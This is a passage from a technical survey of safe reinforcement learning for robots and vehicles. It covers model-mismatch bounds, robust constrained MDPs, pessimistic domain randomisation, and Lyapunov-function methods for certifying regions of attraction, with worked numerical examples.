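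Total variation also doesn't account for how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a deterministic simulator misplaces a robot by one millimetre at every step. The real and simulated next states never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless. But if the robot's expected future cost changes by at most 1 per metre moved, each error changes that cost by at most 0.001. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total excess is at most 0.099.

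Training can undo these advantages, because it changes which states the policy visits. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy can learn to use repeatedly. Accuracy on past data gives little protection against this. One version of the lemma, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), includes a term in the bound for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

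Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall travels at 20 m/s, and the simulator uses the dry-road maximum deceleration of 8 m/s² when the wet road allows only 4 m/s². Over a hundredth of a second of full braking, the simulated speed is wrong by 0.04 m/s. A policy that brakes at 3 m/s² from 70 metres away is unaffected, because the wet road allows that deceleration. But the reward is higher for arriving sooner, so training moves the policy towards hard, late braking. A policy that brakes fully at 26 metres stops one metre short of the wall in the simulator but hits it at about 14 m/s on the wet road.

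One fix is to train with a smaller budget, reduced by the largest possible excess. With a one percent error and $\gamma=0.99$, the reduction is 49.7, which leaves nothing unless the original budget exceeds about half of the maximum cost. The reduction is also the same for the gentle policy and the late-braking one, although only the late-braking policy depends on the uncertain braking force.

### Requiring safety under every plausible model

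A robust CMDP works out the worst case separately for each policy. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of transition models, usually all those within some distance $\rho$ of the nominal model at each state and action, and solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C_P(\pi)\le b .$$

If the real system is in $\mathcal P$, its expected cost is within the budget. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) explain that this problem is harder than an ordinary CMDP because the worst model for the reward generally differs from the worst model for the cost, and both change whenever the policy changes. Two heuristic methods from 2020 computed the worst case for the current policy but then updated the policy in the standard way, which is not guaranteed to improve its worst-case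 performance. Sun and colleagues' algorithm takes a small step that provably improves the worst-case reward, up to an approximation error, and then moves the policy back towards the set of policies that satisfy the constraint under every model in $\mathcal P$.

The primal-dual method of the previous section relies on strong duality, which may not hold when the model is uncertain. Strong duality means that, with the right multiplier $\lambda$, maximising $J-\lambda C$ gives the same value as solving the constrained problem. It holds for a known model because a single policy can reproduce the average visits of any mixture of policies. When the model is uncertain, a policy that matches the mixture's average visits under one possible model generally doesn't match them under another.

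*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves the failure with two states. Translated into costs, the agent earns reward 1 and incurs cost 1 for each step in the first state, and neither in the second. One action stays in the first state. The other returns there with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise moves to the second state, from which the system comes back after one step. Suppose $p$ lies between 0 and 0.5, and $\gamma=0.9$. The two pure policies then give:

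| Policy in the first state | Worst-case cost | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 10 |
| Always try to leave | 6.90 | 5.26 |

With a budget of 8.45, halfway between the two costs, the multiplier method gives a value of 7.63, halfway between the two rewards. A policy that randomises at each step must try to leave about 41 percent of the time to meet the budget, and its worst-case reward is 7.31. The difference of 0.32 is the duality gap. It arises because the reward is lowest when $p=0$ but the cost is highest when $p=0.5$, so the policy has to guard against both.

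If $p$ is fixed, tossing a coin once at the start to decide which pure policy to follow for the whole run achieves 7.63, so allowing such mixtures closes the gap in this example. Finding the policies to mix is still difficult. For a given $\lambda$, the algorithm would have to maximise a worst-case reward minus a worst-case cost that come from different models, and an ordinary solver works with only one model at a time.

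### Why the policy may need to remember past costs

In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show that the best robust policy may depend on the cost incurred so far. In their example, again translated into costs, the agent first receives either reward 1 at cost 1 or no reward at no cost, each with nominal probability one half. Both outcomes lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an idle action with neither. The budget is 1.

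An agent that remembers the first outcome can take the risky action exactly when it has not yet incurred a cost. Its total reward and total cost are then both 1, whatever the probabilities are. An agent without memory must take the risky action with a fixed probability $w$. If the probability of the costly first outcome can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case cost is $0.6+w$, so $w$ can be at most 0.4. The worst-case reward is then $0.4+0.4=0.8$. If the probability were known to be 0.5, the agent could use $w=0.5$ and get an expected reward of 1, so memory would bring no benefit.

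The solution is to add the remaining budget to the state, as in the damage example of Castellano and colleagues. But once a policy depends on the past, it also matters whether the unknown model stays fixed or may change in response to the past. Ganguly and Ghosh give a policy that meets its constraint exactly under every fixed model in the set but violates it if the model can change during the run. Their algorithm protects against changing models, which is more cautious than necessary when the error is constant, as on a road that stays wet throughout the run.

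### How many samples a robust policy needs

The algorithm works backwards from the last of $H$ steps. At each step it queries the simulator afresh for every state-action pair and estimates the transition probabilities. It then computes the worst reward and the worst cost among all models within distance $\rho$ of the estimate. For each state and remaining budget, a small optimisation problem selects the action, or the mixture of two actions, with the highest worst-case reward that still meets the cost constraint. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that about

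$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for a policy whose worst-case expected cost exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. In the previous section's example with $H=10$, this is $10^{10}$, a hundred times the relaxed figure without model uncertainty. Tracking the remaining budget takes more computation but hardly any more samples, because the same simulated transitions serve for every budget level.

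The reward guarantee compares the algorithm only with policies that meet the budget on *every* trajectory the uncertainty set allows. These may earn much less reward than the best policy that meets the budget on average, and it is an open question whether a similar number of samples is enough to match that policy. The theorem also assumes that at least one policy meets the budget on every trajectory.

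The measure of distance affects how restrictive this assumption is. A set based on total variation allows some probability of jumping from any state to any other, including a crash. If a single crash exceeds the budget, no policy meets the budget on every trajectory and the guarantee is empty. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence exclude such jumps, because the divergence is infinite when a real outcome has zero probability in the simulator. But they also exclude any real event that the simulator omits. If the simulated car never skids, it never skids in any model in the set. For KL sets, the sample bound also contains the factor $1/(\rho\,p_{\min})^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With $\rho=0.05$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, this factor raises the figure of $10^{10}$ to $4\times10^{14}$.

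In tests on RiverSwim, a six-state problem in which a swimmer moves against a current, the algorithm's average cost under altered dynamics was 4.4, within the budget of 4.5. Four earlier robust methods had costs between 6.0 and 11.5. The comparison favours the new algorithm because the experimenters chose the budget so that none of the earlier methods could meet it. With budgets of 7 and 30, all the methods stayed within budget in training and earned similar rewards.

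### Errors about states the simulator never reaches

The choice of uncertainty set matters most for events missing from the simulator. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) studies robust learning when the generative model samples from the wrong transition probabilities and the learner knows how large the mismatch can be. It treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the allowed perturbation that gives the lowest reward. The algorithm samples every state-action pair, builds an estimated model and solves the game on that model. It needs about $(1+\kappa)^2S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\kappa$ limits how quickly the set of allowed perturbations changes with the estimated model. The setting has no cost budget, so the theorem guarantees only worst-case reward.

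In one example from Li and colleagues, the real system may move, with a probability of up to $q$, to a state that the simulator never reaches. Once $q$ exceeds 0.02, the action that is best in the simulator is no longer best in the worst case. They gave each of four methods 20,000 interactions with the simulator and varied $q$ from 0.001 to 0.5. Only their own method found the robust policy every time. Two robust methods that could only follow the simulator's transitions never reached that state, so they could not estimate its value. Querying the state directly avoids this problem. Sample counts for a correct simulator do not show this advantage.

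### Training across many simulators

Robust optimisation is hard to scale to robots, so engineers more often use domain randomisation. They draw physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from a chosen distribution and train one policy on many simulators $P_\xi$. In a CMDP, this method maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. A policy can meet this limit by incurring no cost in half of the simulators and twice the limit in the other half, and the real system may resemble the costly half. In *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism for rewards, where the average may overestimate performance on the real system. They instead optimise a lower bound on that performance, which requires a known upper bound on the distance between the simulators and the real system. When no such upper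 bound is known, they suggest using the largest possible distance, which makes the policy overly conservative.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep domain randomisation but add a penalty to the cost. (The name stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization".) They start from a version of the simulation lemma that takes account of both the states visited and the distance between outcomes:

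$$C^*(\pi)\le\mathbb E_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_\xi\,\mathbb E_{(x,u)\sim d_\xi}\big[D(P_\xi,P^*)(x,u)\big].$$

Here $d_\xi$ weights states and actions by how often the policy visits them in simulator $\xi$. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $L$ limits how fast the policy's expected future cost can change with the state.

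Adding $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest discrepancy over all simulators to each step's cost would make the real policy safe. If the average penalised cost is within the budget in simulation, the real cost is within the budget too. But the designer knows neither $L$ nor the discrepancy, since both depend on the real system. The algorithm therefore uses the variation among simulators as a substitute:

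1. Draw a batch of simulators for running the policy and, for each of them, a further group of $n$ simulators.
2. Run the policy. At each state $x$ and action $u$, ask every simulator in the group for a next state.
3. Compute the variance of these next states for each coordinate, and add the variances together to get $s^2(x,u)$.
4. Replace the cost $c(x,u)$ with $c(x,u)+w\,s^2(x,u)$, where $w$ is a penalty weight.
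5. Pass the penalised data to any CMDP solver, with the original budget.

The method needs no worst-case optimisation, and the extra simulation adds little to the training time for groups of up to 32. In three simulated tasks, groups of eight or more were enough to keep the cost within budget.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

To test SPiDR, As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then ran each one for five trials on a remote-controlled race car or ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car incurred a cost for leaving the arena and for hitting obstacles, with the collision cost proportional to its kinetic energy. The robot incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. SPiDR kept the measured cost within the budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation far exceeded the budget, although it had met the constraint in simulation.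 On the car it also earned less reward, because it often overshot the target.

The experimenters also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method that trains on a single nominal simulator. With its default settings, RAMU followed the commands on the Go1 in 12 percent of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The experimenters suggest that RAMU might do better if combined with domain randomisation. On the car, they also tried tightening the training budget, but even a budget of zero did not make the real car safe, because the solver failed to find a policy that met it.

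These results show a large difference between the methods, but they give little information about rare failures. If a policy completes ten trials without a fall, its chance of falling could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The procedure for choosing the penalty weight also uses the real machine, starting with a large weight and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. Only the first deployment uses no real data, and its safety depends on knowing beforehand how large the starting weight must be.

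### When the simulators share an error

The safety theorem holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the true discrepancy multiplied by $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm computes $s^2$ entirely from simulated data, so its value at a given state and action does not depend on how wrong the simulators are. Suppose the vehicle's maximum deceleration is distributed uniformly between 7 and 9 m/s² across the simulators. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the variance of the simulated speeds is about 0.0033, whether the real road is dry, wet or icy. If the simulators vary the vehicle's mass but all use the same dry-road deceleration, the simulated speeds under full braking are identical, so their variance is zero and no finite weight produces a penalty.

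The SPiDR paper gives an example in which ordinary domain randomisation fails because all the simulators underestimate the probability of entering a costly state by the same small amount. The policy that is best in simulation uses exactly the cost budget there and exceeds it in reality. Changing how often training uses each simulator has no effect, since they all contain the same error. Widening the parameter range may not help either. In the simulated race car task, domain randomisation stayed unsafe even with the throttle range widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

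The proof by As and colleagues that the variance can bound the discrepancy needs further assumptions. Both the real system and every individual simulator must be within a known KL divergence of the average simulator, and the sampled next states must always vary by some minimum amount. The resulting bound includes a term for this divergence, which adding simulators cannot reduce. The wet road violates the divergence assumption, because a deceleration of 4 m/s² has zero probability when every simulator uses a value between 7 and 9. A finite constant $L$ may also not exist. If any crash costs 1 and the vehicle has no random disturbances, its expected future cost jumps at the point where it can no longer stop, so no finite $L$ works. A cost based on impact energy, like the one for the race car's collisions, avoids this jump because a vehicle that only just fails to stop hits the wall slowly.

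Even so, the penalty can help with errors that all the simulators share. In the simulated race car task, the training models left out tyre forces, which the test model included. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the budget. This is probably because the simulators disagree most where the motion is sensitive to small changes, and omitted forces often matter in the same places. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the variance was largest near the unstable upright position and generally grew with the size of the action. Penalising the variance favours gentler behaviour, which tends to be safer under many kinds of model error. For a shared error in the braking figure, the designer would still need a braking test on the wet road.

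## Building a Lyapunov function from a system model

The simulator methods bound an average cost. With equations of motion, an engineer can prove that every trajectory from a set of starting states returns to the goal and stays within known limits on the way. A Lyapunov function lets the engineer prove this without solving the equations. The proof applies to the nominal model $f$, so the constructions below treat the residual $d$ as zero.

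### The decrease condition

Suppose a policy $\pi$ controls the system, so that $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t))$, and the goal is $x=0$. Let $V$ be a continuous function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. A level set consists of all states with $V(x)\le\rho$ for some number $\rho$. The decrease condition on this set is

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x)\quad\text{for every } x\neq 0 \text{ with } V(x)\le\rho .$$

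In continuous time, the rate of change $\dot V=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))$ must be negative instead.

If the level set is bounded and the dynamics and policy are continuous, the whole set lies within the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it, because $V$ would have to rise above $\rho$. Along the trajectory, $V$ keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose this limit were a positive number $v$. The trajectory would then stay among the states with $v\le V(x)\le\rho$. This set is closed and bounded and excludes the goal, so $V$ would decrease by at least some fixed $m>0$ at each step. It would eventually fall below $v$, a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and the state converges to the goal.

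The decrease condition must hold on a complete level set. If $V$ falls at every state of some other region, the trajectory can still leave that region and reach states where $V$ rises. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that the theorem replaces a difficult test of long-run convergence with a test of a single step.

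The scalar system $x_{t+1}=g\,x_t+u_t$ shows how this works. Take $g=1.2$, $V(x)=x^2$ and the policy $u=-0.7x$, clipped to the input limits of $-1$ and $1$. Clipping begins at $|x|=1/0.7\approx1.43$. Below that, the next state is $0.5x$, so $V$ falls to a quarter of its value. For larger positive $x$, the next state is $1.2x-1$, which is smaller than $x$ as long as

$$1.2x-1<x,\quad\text{or}\quad x<\frac{1}{g-1}=5 .$$

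Negative states behave symmetrically, so $V$ falls for every nonzero $x$ of size below 5, and every level set with $\rho<25$ is certified. A trajectory from $x=4$ passes through 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27 and reaches 0.71 after eight steps. At $x=5$ the full input holds the state in place. Beyond 5 the input is too weak, and the distance from 5 grows by 20 percent per step. A start at 5.1 leads to 5.12, then 5.144, and the state keeps growing without bound. No other policy or choice of $V$ could enlarge the region, because the actuator sets the limit.

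### Mechanical energy

In systems with more than one dimension, the difficulty is to find a suitable $V$. For a mechanical system, the energy is a natural candidate. Consider a pendulum at angle $\theta$ from its hanging position, with angular velocity $\omega$ and friction coefficient $k>0$. In units where its mass, its length and the strength of gravity are 1, it obeys $\dot\omega=-\sin\theta-k\omega$. Its energy is

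$$E=\tfrac12\omega^2+1-\cos\theta,\qquad \dot E=\omega\dot\omega+\omega\sin\theta=-k\omega^2 .$$

The energy never rises, but it stops falling for an instant whenever the pendulum turns round, so the strict condition does not hold. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, handles this case with LaSalle's theorem, which states that the system converges to the largest set of states in which it can remain forever with $\dot V=0$. The pendulum can remain at rest only at the bottom or exactly upright, because it starts moving again if it stops at any other angle. The upright position has an energy of 2, so any level set around the bottom with $E\le\rho<2$ contains only the hanging position as a resting point and lies within its region of attraction.

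This proof holds for any positive friction coefficient, so the designer doesn't have to measure it. But energy is lowest when the pendulum hangs straight down, and many tasks require it to balance upright. A controller can instead reduce $V=\tfrac12(E-2)^2$, half the squared difference between the pendulum's energy $E$ and the energy of the upright position. Tedrake shows that for a pole on a moving cart, this only brings the system to the right energy. The pole can be at any angle with that energy, so a separate controller has to take over near the top and hold it there.

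### A quadratic function from a linear model

Near the goal, most smooth systems behave almost linearly. If the linearised system under the chosen policy is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$, the designer picks a positive definite matrix $Q$, for instance the identity, and solves

$$A^\top M A-M=-Q$$

for the matrix $M$. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, there is exactly one solution, and $V(x)=x^\top Mx$ falls by $x^\top Qx$ at each step of the linear system. In the scalar example, $A=1.2-0.7=0.5$, and choosing $Q=0.75$ gives $M=1$ and hence $V=x^2$.

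This method requires only the derivatives of the model at the goal, but for the same reason it does not reveal how large the certified region is. The linear model of the scalar system leaves out the input limits, so it predicts that $V$ falls to a quarter at every step from any distance. To find the boundary at 5, the designer has to go back to the full model. A continuous-time example from Tedrake is $\dot x=-x+x^3$. Its linearisation $\dot x=-x$ gives $V=\tfrac12x^2$, and in the full model

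$$\dot V=-x^2+x^4,$$

which is negative only for $0<|x|<1$. This is again the exact region of attraction, but in higher dimensions the level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, which usually fill only part of the region. The method also gives no answer when the linear model is on the edge of stability. The system $\dot x=-x^3$ converges to zero from everywhere, but its linearisation is $\dot x=0$.

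### Sum-of-squares programming

If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for $V$ among polynomials of a chosen degree. Checking whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard in general, so the search requires it to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, a stricter condition that guarantees it is never negative. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as $m(x)^\top G\,m(x)$, where $m(x)$ lists products of the variables and $G$ is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, finds such matrices efficiently.

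To certify a level set, the program looks for a sum of squares $s(x)$ that makes

$$-\dot V(x)-s(x)\,\big(\rho-V(x)\big)$$

a sum of squares too. Inside the level set, $\rho-V$ is nonnegative, so $-\dot V$ must be as well. For $\dot x=-x+x^3$ and $V=x^2$, the choice $s=2x^2$ and $\rho=1$ works, because $-\dot V=2x^2-2x^4=2x^2(1-V)$. The expression above is then exactly zero, and the factorisation shows that $V$ falls strictly wherever $0<|x|<1$.

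*LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) used this technique to verify regions around many local linear controllers and join them into one policy that covers much of a bounded state space. The main practical obstacle is the size of the matrix $G$, which for polynomials of degree 6 has 286 rows with 10 state variables and 5,456 rows with 30. Contacts, clipped inputs and friction with sudden jumps are also not polynomial, so the designer must split the model into pieces or approximate it.

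A failed search does not prove instability. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. A simple example is

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2 .$$

The function $V=\log(1+x_1^2)+x_2^2$ proves that this system converges from every state, but $x_1$ can grow enormously on the way. The trajectory from $(1,10)$ passes through about $(810,1)$, and the one from $(1,20)$ passes through about $(8.9\text{ million},1)$. No polynomial decreases along all such trajectories, and *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials does either.

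This example depends on behaviour far from the goal. On bounded regions the prospects are better: *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a result by Peet that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists if the system converges exponentially fast near the goal. Without exponential convergence, the search can fail at any distance. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, constructed a stable two-variable system with cubic equations and integer coefficients that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a tiny neighbourhood of the goal. In terms of the distance $R$ from the goal and the angle $\theta$, it is

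$$\dot R=R^3(-1+5\cos2\theta),\qquad \dot\theta=R^2 .$$

The state circles the goal, moving outwards at some angles and inwards at others, but getting closer overall. The function $V=R^2e^{-5\sin2\theta}$ falls at the rate $\dot V=-2R^2V$, but it varies by a factor of about 22,000 around each circle. Liu and Fitzsimmons show that a polynomial cannot vary sharply enough for its degree. They compare Fourier coefficients and find that two terms would have to add up to at least 5/2, but neither can exceed 1. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

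### The value function of a control problem

Reinforcement learning algorithms often compute a Lyapunov function as a by-product. Give every state and action a running cost $q(x,u)$ that is positive everywhere except at the goal. (This cost measures distance from the goal and is separate from the safety cost $c$.) If $V(x)$ is the total running cost of following $\pi$ from $x$ onwards, then

$$V(x)=q(x,\pi(x))+V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big),$$

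so $V$ falls at each step by exactly the running cost. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this fact to obtain candidates for $V$ in their experiments.

In the scalar example with $q=0.75x^2$, the value function $V$ equals $x^2$ up to $|x|=1.43$. It then rises faster than $x^2$, to about 57 at $x=4$, and grows without limit as $x$ approaches 5. $V$ is finite exactly on the region of attraction, so it accounts for the input limits, which the linear model left out.

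The argument requires an undiscounted total. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the next value is $(V(x)-q)/\gamma$, which is smaller than $V(x)$ only if the per-step cost $q$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)V(x)$. At $x=5$ the state never moves and $q=18.75$ at every step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the value is 1,875, which is finite even though the system never approaches the goal.

Computing an exact value function also requires a complete model and, in many dimensions, an infeasible amount of computation. Tedrake notes that an optimal value function must satisfy an exact equation at every state, whereas a Lyapunov function only needs to decrease at some rate. An approximate value function may therefore work as a Lyapunov function, but the designer has to check the decrease condition separately. *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares* combines value functions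 and Lyapunov functions by computing polynomial upper and lower bounds on the value function. Designers can also train a neural network as $V$, but this raises its own verification problems.

### Letting an agent choose among safe controllers

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) is an early use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning. Its method restricts the agent's actions in advance instead of checking the learned policy afterwards. Each action runs one of several ready-made controllers for a fixed time, and each controller lowers $V$ by at least $\Delta$ unless it reaches the goal set. From state $x$, the agent therefore reaches the goal set within $\lceil V(x)/\Delta \rceil$ actions whatever it chooses, so the guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, including one that explores at random.

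Their main test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. The motor's maximum torque was 0.225, less than a quarter of what it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Without friction, a torque $u$ changes the energy at the rate $\dot E=\omega u$. Perkins and Barto therefore designed two controllers that push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and one with half. Both controllers reduce the torque where it would otherwise balance gravity and leave the pendulum stuck. With $V=2-E$, each lowers $V$ by at least a fixed amount every second it runs. Once $E$ reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top. Its energy never exceeds 2, which also limits its speed.

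The experimenters compared this agent with three others that had fewer built-in guarantees. Each agent learned in 25 separate runs of 20,000 trials. After every trial, they tested the agent without exploration. They stopped trials after about 900 seconds.

| Controllers the agent could choose | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
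|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torque | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque and a linear balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

Only the first agent reached the goal in every trial. Offering safe controllers alongside others did not ensure this, as the second row shows. In the end, though, the safe agent was the slowest. Near a turning point $\omega$ is small, so pushing with the motion adds little energy. Pushing briefly against the motion is quicker because it turns the pendulum round sooner, but the safe agent could not do this because it temporarily raises $V$.

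Experiments with a simulated three-jointed robot arm, where $V$ was the quadratic function of a linear controller, gave a similar result. After training, the restricted agent's average cost was 320, against 284 for an unrestricted one. But the highest cost in a single test was 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it.

Perkins and Barto acknowledge that their method assumes known dynamics, and that an agent could then learn in simulation instead. For unknown dynamics, they suggest finding a single $V$ that decreases for every system in a given class.

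### A Lyapunov function for a cost budget

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to constrained Markov decision processes. The budget in these problems applies to a whole run, so it is hard to tell whether an action at one state is acceptable. The method turns the budget into a separate condition at each state.

They assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps and that the designer has a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the budget. The baseline could be the policy with the lowest possible cost. They add a nonnegative allowance $e(x)$ to the safety cost $c(x)$ of each state and define

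$$V(x)=\mathbb E_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(c(x_t)+e(x_t)\big)\;\Big|\;x_0=x\Big],$$

where the sum runs until the end of the run. A new policy $\pi$ is acceptable if, at every state,

$$c(x)+\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[V(x')\mid x\big]\le V(x).$$

On average, $V$ must fall at each step by at least the cost just incurred. Summing these inequalities along a run shows that the new policy's expected total cost is at most $V(x_0)$. The allowances are small enough that $V(x_0)\le b$, so the new policy meets the budget. The condition is easy to impose because it is linear in the action probabilities at each state.

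The simplest choice is to spread the unused budget evenly across steps. If the budget is 5 and the baseline has an expected cost of 1 and takes 40 steps on average, each step gets an allowance of $(5-1)/40=0.1$. At any state, the new policy's expected cost, as measured with $V$, may then exceed the baseline's by up to 0.1.

The algorithm, called safe policy iteration, computes $V$ for the current policy, finds the best acceptable action probabilities at each state, and makes the result the new baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence meets the budget and earns at least as much reward as the one before, but not that the sequence reaches the best policy. Their optimality theorem uses a different allowance and requires the baseline to be very close to optimal. With a budget of 5, costs of at most 1 per step and runs of up to 200 steps, the action probabilities at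 each state may differ from the optimal ones by at most $5/(2\cdot200^2)\approx0.00006$ in total variation, even if the baseline incurs no cost. Few starting policies would qualify, and Chow and colleagues note that the condition is hard to check.

The experiments used a grid of 25 by 25 squares in which an agent had to reach a destination quickly while crossing at most five obstacles on average. Each move had a 5 percent chance of going to a random neighbouring square. When the transition probabilities were known, safe policy iteration stayed within the obstacle limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50 percent. Four more conservative methods also stayed within the limit but barely improved on the baseline. A method based on Lagrange multipliers came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the limit as the obstacles became denser. On a 60 by 60 grid,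 safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds. An exact linear program took more than 9,500 seconds but found the optimal policy.

Chow and colleagues also tested versions that estimate $V$ with neural networks and do not know the transition probabilities. These versions started from a random policy, so they were not safe at first. Once they had found a policy within the budget, their later policies stayed within it. This result is experimental, because the proof requires an exact $V$. Even with an exact $V$, the proof bounds only the expected cost.

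Later work extended this construction to robots with continuous actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) either projects the policy's parameters onto the set that satisfies the condition at each state or adds a layer to the policy network that corrects its actions. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) starts from the same condition. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the classical decrease condition and learned the dynamics to enlarge the certified region. According to Kushwaha and Biron, the most active line of research since 2022 combines Lyapunov and barrier functions. They list an open problem for methods that use only Lyapunov functions, which is whether a certificate remains valid when a learned approximation replaces $V$ or when the system encounters conditions unlike its training data.

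## Enlarging a certified region while learning the dynamics

The decrease condition for $V$ depends on the dynamics only through the next state, so a designer who does not know the dynamics exactly can check the condition against the worst next state that the data allow. This certifies a smaller region than exact knowledge would. The system can safely collect more data inside that region. The new data narrow the range of possible next states, so the condition holds on a larger region. Berkenkamp and colleagues built this cycle into a reinforcement learning algorithm in 2017.

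### The scalar example with an uncertain growth factor

Suppose the true growth factor in $x_{t+1}=g\,x_t+u_t$ is 1.2, but the designer knows only that it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. The policy is again $u=-0.7x$, clipped at $-1$ and $1$. Without clipping, the next state lies between $0.4x$ and $0.6x$. With clipping, the largest possible next state for positive $x$ is $1.3x-1$, which is smaller than $x$ as long as

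$$x<\frac{1}{1.3-1}\approx 3.33 .$$

The certified region is therefore $|x|<3.33$, while the true region of attraction extends to 5.

Suppose a sensor measures the next state to within 0.06. At $x=0.5$, a reading determines $g$ only to within 0.12, which is no better than what the designer already knows. At $x=3$, it determines $g$ to within 0.02. If the system applies $u=-1$ there and the sensor reads 2.6, then $g$ lies between 1.18 and 1.22, and the certified region grows to $1/0.22\approx4.55$. An equally accurate reading at $x=4.5$ would extend it to 4.69. More data can move the limit closer to 5 but not past it.

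The learner may also try actions that its policy would not take, as long as the next state stays in the certified region. Before the first measurement, this requires $1.3x+u<3.33$ for positive $x$. At $x=2$, any action below 0.73 is safe, but at $x=3$ the action must be below $-0.57$.

One reading helps this much only because the designer knows the error is proportional to $x$. If the error could be any smooth function of $x$, a reading at 3 would give information mainly about nearby states, and the region would have to grow in smaller steps.

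### The algorithm

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier version that keeps the policy fixed. It works in continuous time, where $\dot V=\nabla V\cdot(f+d)$ depends linearly on the residual $d$, so a Gaussian process for $d$ gives one for $\dot V$. The method certifies the largest level set on which the upper confidence bound on $\dot V$ is negative. The 2017 algorithm works in discrete time and also improves the policy, which can enlarge the region of attraction itself.

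Let $\mu_n(x,u)$ be the next state predicted after $n$ measurements, including the nominal model's contribution, and let $\sigma_n(x,u)$ be the sum of the standard deviations of its components. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so if $L_V$ is one for $V$, two states at distance $r$ have values of $V$ that differ by at most $L_V r$. As long as the confidence band holds, $V$ at the next state is at most

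$$U_n(x,u)=V\big(\mu_n(x,u)\big)+L_V\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u).$$

The algorithm starts with a nominal model, a Gaussian process for its error, and a policy that is safe near the goal. It then repeats five steps.

1. Adjust the policy, a neural network, to reduce the predicted long-run running cost, with a penalty wherever $U_n$ is not far enough below $V$.
2. Find the largest $\rho_n$ for which $U_n(x,\pi(x))$ is below $V(x)$ by a required amount at every grid point with $V(x)\le\rho_n$.
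3. Find pairs of a state $x$ in this level set and an action $u$ with $U_n(x,u)\le\rho_n$. These actions keep the system in the level set for at least one step, after which the certified policy can take over.
4. Among these pairs, choose the one where the confidence interval for $V$ at the next state is widest.
5. Drive the system to that state, with the certified policy as a backup near the boundary. Apply the action, measure the next state and update the Gaussian process.

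The safety proof does not depend on how well the first step works. If the certified region is smaller under a new policy than under the old one, the learner can go back to the old policy.

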